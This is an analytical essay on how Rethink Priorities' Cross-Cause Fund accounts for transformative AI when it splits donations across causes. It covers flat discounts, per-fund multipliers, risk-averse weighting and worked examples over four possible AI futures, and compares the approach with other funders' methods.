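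The flat discount used in 2026 has another weakness, which is that it treats a chance of success as a smaller but certain gain. A model that Rethink Priorities released in 2023 avoided this by running 150,000 simulations and deciding at random in each one whether a project succeeded. A project with a 30% chance of failure achieved nothing in about 30% of the runs, whereas a flat discount would have given it 70% of its value in every run. The average is the same, but the difference matters to a donor who dislikes the risk of achieving nothing. Such a donor would rather free 60 hens for certain than have a 60% chance of freeing 100.

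The 2023 model represented upheaval in much less detail. Users could set a yearly risk of extinction for each future era, and by default the calculation stopped after a thousand years. The model included AI as a risk that a project might reduce or accidentally increase, but AI did not change the estimated value of a bednet or a cage-free campaign.

The fund says it was still using the single discount when it made its first grants. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that these grants totalled more than $700,000.

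### Why a 90% discount changed so little

One commenter doubted that 46% of the money should go to ordinary animal welfare projects when AI was progressing so fast. Davis replied that a higher discount would not change the allocation much. Even with a 90% discount, AI work did not get much more money, and work on catastrophic risks as a whole got less.

Going from 40% to 90% divides the other seven funds' scores by six, which cannot change their order relative to each other. Only the AI fund can gain, and it gains surprisingly little for such a large cut to the others. A worked example from Rethink Priorities suggests why. The example uses data from March 2026, a worldview that gives animals no weight, and no AI discount.

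| Fund | Score at face value | Score when sceptical of the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The right-hand column gives full weight to the lowest 97.5% of simulated outcomes. Above that, the weight is

e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5)(p − 97.5))

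where p is the percentile. An outcome at the 98th percentile keeps about 22% of its weight, one at the 99th keeps 1%, and anything above the 99.9th keeps none. Nearly all the value of preventing extinction lies in that top slice. Without it, the chance that the work backfires outweighs the rest, and the AI fund's score becomes hugely negative. Dividing GiveWell's 19,796 by six leaves about 3,300, which still beats a negative number. No discount short of 100% would send this worldview's money to AI.

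A worldview that uses averages without adjusting them doesn't switch easily to the AI fund either. Biosecurity starts with just over ten times the AI fund's score. A 90% discount reduces it to 1.12 × 10³⁰, still slightly more than AI's 1.10 × 10³⁰, and nuclear work is also just ahead. The AI fund would receive money only after the first grants had lowered the scores of the causes ahead of it. The default worldviews use other numbers, but the example shows that even a very large discount can fall just short of changing the result.

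Aggregation further limits the effect when each worldview has its own share of the budget, because a discount cannot move money between worldviews. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything more than a century away, and so excluded most of the value of preventing extinction.

The fall in spending on catastrophic risks must come from the way the model combines worldviews. Within any one worldview, the discount does not change biosecurity's position relative to hens, and AI gains on both, so total spending on catastrophic risks should rise or stay the same. Davis's explanation, that the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work, is therefore incomplete. Since the head of the organisation could only guess at the cause, donors will find it even harder to identify.

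The test is therefore weak evidence about how much AI should change a donor's plans. In this model, whether work on keeping humans in control gets funded depends more on how a worldview treats the most optimistic 2.5% of outcomes than on the chance of a takeover.

### A separate multiplier for each fund

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later version that replaces the single discount with an AI multiplier for each fund, which can lower or raise the fund's estimated value. The model handles extinction separately, as an event that cuts a fund's impact short.

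Giving each cause its own multiplier fixes the most obvious fault in the old discount. Davis had already conceded that biosecurity might deserve different treatment, because protective equipment would also help in some AI disasters. Animal charities might also gain if AI made farms much cheaper to monitor. If biosecurity had a multiplier of 1.2 and a farm animal fund had one of 0.3, AI would quadruple biosecurity's value relative to the fund's. Under the old discount, their relative value stayed the same.

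The new version also splits the old weights for the six periods into two factors, one for cluelessness and one for wash-out. Wash-out here includes the chance that the future is smaller than the model assumes. Each factor runs from 0, which excludes a period, to 1, which counts it in full. Someone who thinks a law will probably have lapsed by 2060, but is sure it would do good if it survived, can now set a low wash-out factor and leave the cluelessness factor at 1.

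Double counting becomes easier when more parameters can reflect the same concern. A donor who expects AI to halve a campaign's value might set its multiplier at 0.5 and then halve the wash-out factors for the same reason, leaving the campaign with only a quarter of its value. Extinction can also be counted twice, because it is modelled separately but also reduces the size of the future.

Multipliers can change a ranking only when the scores are close. In the face-value example, biosecurity's score is more than 10²⁶ times GiveWell's, so no plausible pair of multipliers could reverse their order. The order depends instead on whether the worldview counts the period beyond 500 years. Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, confirmed that almost any weight above zero for that period gives work on extinction an enormous score. Risk-averse worldviews and those that ignore the far future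 keep that score from determining the whole budget, and those are the worldviews in which an AI multiplier can make a difference.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the team sets the effect of AI on each fund once, for every worldview, although worldviews can differ on hens, risk and the far future. In the launch version, each worldview could have its own AI discount. A donor with unusual expectations about AI can still enter them in the Donor Compass, a public tool that runs a version of the model.

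A multiplier also fails for work that has no value without advanced AI, because multiplying zero gives zero. This could be true of work on digital minds, which Rethink Priorities may add later. Anyone who estimates the value of such work has to include AI in the estimate from the start.

### Three programmes in four futures

An invented example illustrates a more direct method. Fast relief, such as medicine for people who are ill today, has the same value in every future because its benefits arrive before the transition. Slow reform, such as a campaign to change how companies buy eggs, works only if the world stays recognisable. Work on lasting rules could do a great deal of good if the public keeps control, but if a small group takes control, it might use the rules for its own purposes.

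| Programme | Recognisable | Transformed, broad human control | Transformed, small group in control | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast relief | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow reform | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting rules | 0 | 25 | −5 | 0 |

Multiplying these values by the probabilities of the four futures, in the same order, gives each programme's expected value.

| Probabilities | Fast relief | Slow reform | Lasting rules |
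|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | 10 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 10 | 6.9 | 6 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | 10 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Slow reform narrowly wins with the probabilities in the top row. If 10 percentage points move from a recognisable world to broad control of a transformed one, lasting rules win easily, even though the chance that humans stay in charge remains 80%. If 20 points then move from broad control to control by a small group, fast relief wins. This second shift changes only how many humans have a say, since the chances of human control and a recognisable world stay at 80% and 20%. Fast relief also wins in the bottom row, where humans have a 50% chance of losing control.

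Applying the same discount to all three programmes could not produce these reversals, because it would shrink every total by the same proportion. Exempting lasting rules from the discount, much as the launch version exempted AI work, would not produce all of them, because relief and reform also swap ranks.

Separate multipliers can do better, but someone has to work them out. Slow reform's multiplier, relative to its value in a recognisable world, is 0.34 in the top row (10.2 ÷ 30) and 0.22 in the bottom row. Choosing between these numbers means taking a view on the four futures, even if that view is unstated. Lasting rules have no multiplier because they are worth nothing in a recognisable world.

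Which future arrives is a question of fact, so each worldview can average over the possible futures before it bargains with the others. Treating each future as another worldview, and combining them all with the existing method, can give a worse result. With the second row's probabilities, it would put 20% of the money into reform for the recognisable future, 50% into rules for broad control, and 30% into relief for the other two futures. That split is worth 10.5 on average, while spending everything on rules is worth 12. Splitting the money can be a fair compromise between moral views that nobody knows how to reconcile, and diminishing returns might still justify a split across futures.

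### Who holds power, and other gaps

None of the Cross-Cause Fund's units measures control. For humans, the current version counts years of life saved, years lived by people born later, years of disability and doublings of income. These units would barely reflect the harm of a dictatorship that kept everyone alive and fairly rich, or of an AI takeover that killed no one. One estimate is that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction. If that is right, modelling extinction separately covers only part of the problem, and the multipliers would have to account for the rest.

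The fund's estimates for work on catastrophes also rely on what Duffy calls the "Time of Perils", the idea that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will drop if it survives. A project that helps humanity survive this period therefore gets credit for a very long future. Duffy acknowledges that the risk might never drop, and wants later versions to allow for that. Another problem is that the project gets the same credit whether people go on to live under a cruel ruler or a good government.

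An average can also hide harm. In the second row of the example, lasting rules score 12 even though they do damage if a small group takes charge. One of the risk profiles Rethink Priorities describes multiplies harmful outcomes by five. Applying it to each future separately would lower the score to 0.5 × 25 − 0.1 × 25, or 10, and the rules would only tie with fast relief. If the model received a single multiplier already averaged over the futures, there would be no separate harmful outcome to multiply by five.

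Links between causes are missing too. Most inputs are single figures rather than ranges, and Rethink Priorities says the model does not yet properly capture indirect effects or interactions between funders. When it released the 2023 model, Rethink Priorities warned that correlations it had left out might reverse the results. For example, a project with a 2% chance of preventing extinction and a 1% chance of causing it has an expected value of +1 if the future is worth 100 in both cases. Its expected value is −1 if it backfires mainly in futures where humanity would have spread through space, and those futures are worth 300.

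The division of money among AI, biosecurity and nuclear work is especially uncertain because it depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each area. Rethink Priorities says that small changes in those shares can shift a large part of the allocation. Its *Cross-Cause Fund* page, which presents the current split to donors, therefore expresses less confidence in this part of the split than in the rest.

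Finally, the model covers where money goes but not when to spend it. Rethink Priorities separately suggests, as a rule of thumb, that donors give away at least 2% to 8% of their money over the whole period before transformative AI, and more if they worry about AI safety or doubt that such AI will arrive within a decade. A donor who followed the minimum could hold back more than 90%, so the timing decision might matter more for them than anything the model covers.

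### How other funders allow for AI

Most funders do not publish anything as elaborate. GiveWell makes a small yearly allowance for upheaval. Coefficient Giving requires each dollar it spends on global health and wellbeing to do at least as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. AI affects how fast the foundation spends rather than how it scores a grant.

The foundation presents this as a judgement, and two of the people who explain the decision expect transformative AI at different times. The foundation has also invited proposals for work on what such AI means for its health programmes. Relying on judgement requires few invented numbers, but outsiders cannot test how the $1 billion the foundation gave to GiveWell's recommendations would change if it expected transformative AI five years later.

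Open Philanthropy (since renamed) planned to divide its capital into separate buckets for different worldviews. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Separate buckets prevent a worldview with astronomical value estimates from taking the whole budget. They also make the budget slow to respond to AI, because new evidence can change what a bucket funds but doesn't shift money between buckets until someone decides to resize them.

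### Are more inputs worth inventing?

Scoring eight funds in four futures takes 32 values and three probabilities (the fourth follows from the others), compared with eight multipliers. Almost none of the 32 values would be based on data. In the example, lasting rules score above fast relief in the second row only because they are worth 25 under broad human control. If they were worth 15, they would score 7, below fast relief, and nobody can measure which value is closer to the truth.

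The existing inputs are hardly more certain. The Humane League, an animal charity, reported freeing two hens from cages per dollar spent between 2015 and 2024. In a comment on the fund's first grants, Duffy explained that Rethink Priorities multiplied this figure by 6 to 15 because the report did not account for how much sooner the hens left their cages. The team then cut the result by 70% because the next dollar probably achieves less than past spending did. Duffy called the 70% "a rough guess". Averaging the result with a separate evaluation gave about 10 hens per dollar. A cut of 40% instead of 70% would have doubled the estimate based on the charity's report, which is as large a change as many people would make for AI.

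Every additional judgement gives more influence to the people who make it. Nick Laing, a commenter on the launch, worried that researchers who had mostly worked on animals and catastrophic risks were making perhaps hundreds of subjective choices. Davis disputed that description of the team and pointed out that many inputs have effects that are hard to predict, which makes it difficult to bias the result, even unconsciously. That is a reasonable argument, but the same unpredictability makes the inputs hard for critics to check.

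A $1 million investment in modelling pays for itself if it improves how well donors spend $200 million by 0.5%. Rethink Priorities argues that an improvement of just 0.001% could justify that investment when donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars, but this arithmetic is wrong, since 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000. Even so, 0.5% is a small improvement when causes differ as much as these do. In the example, a donor who relied on the top row's probabilities when the second row's were correct would choose slow reform and get 7.5 instead of 12, a loss of more than a third.

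Researchers could get most of that gain without estimating 32 new numbers. Fast relief is worth about the same in every future, so it needs only one multiplier. Separate estimates for each future are worthwhile for the few programmes whose value changes sharply, or changes sign, depending on who is in charge. Researchers could then run the model with several sets of probabilities, including one that only shifts probability from futures the public controls to futures a small group controls. Rethink Priorities is preparing an analysis of how sensitive its allocation is to its inputs, and could include this test. Donors could stop arguing about what AI means for a grant if the fund's share hardly changed, and if it changed a lot, they would know which of the guessed numbers to research first.
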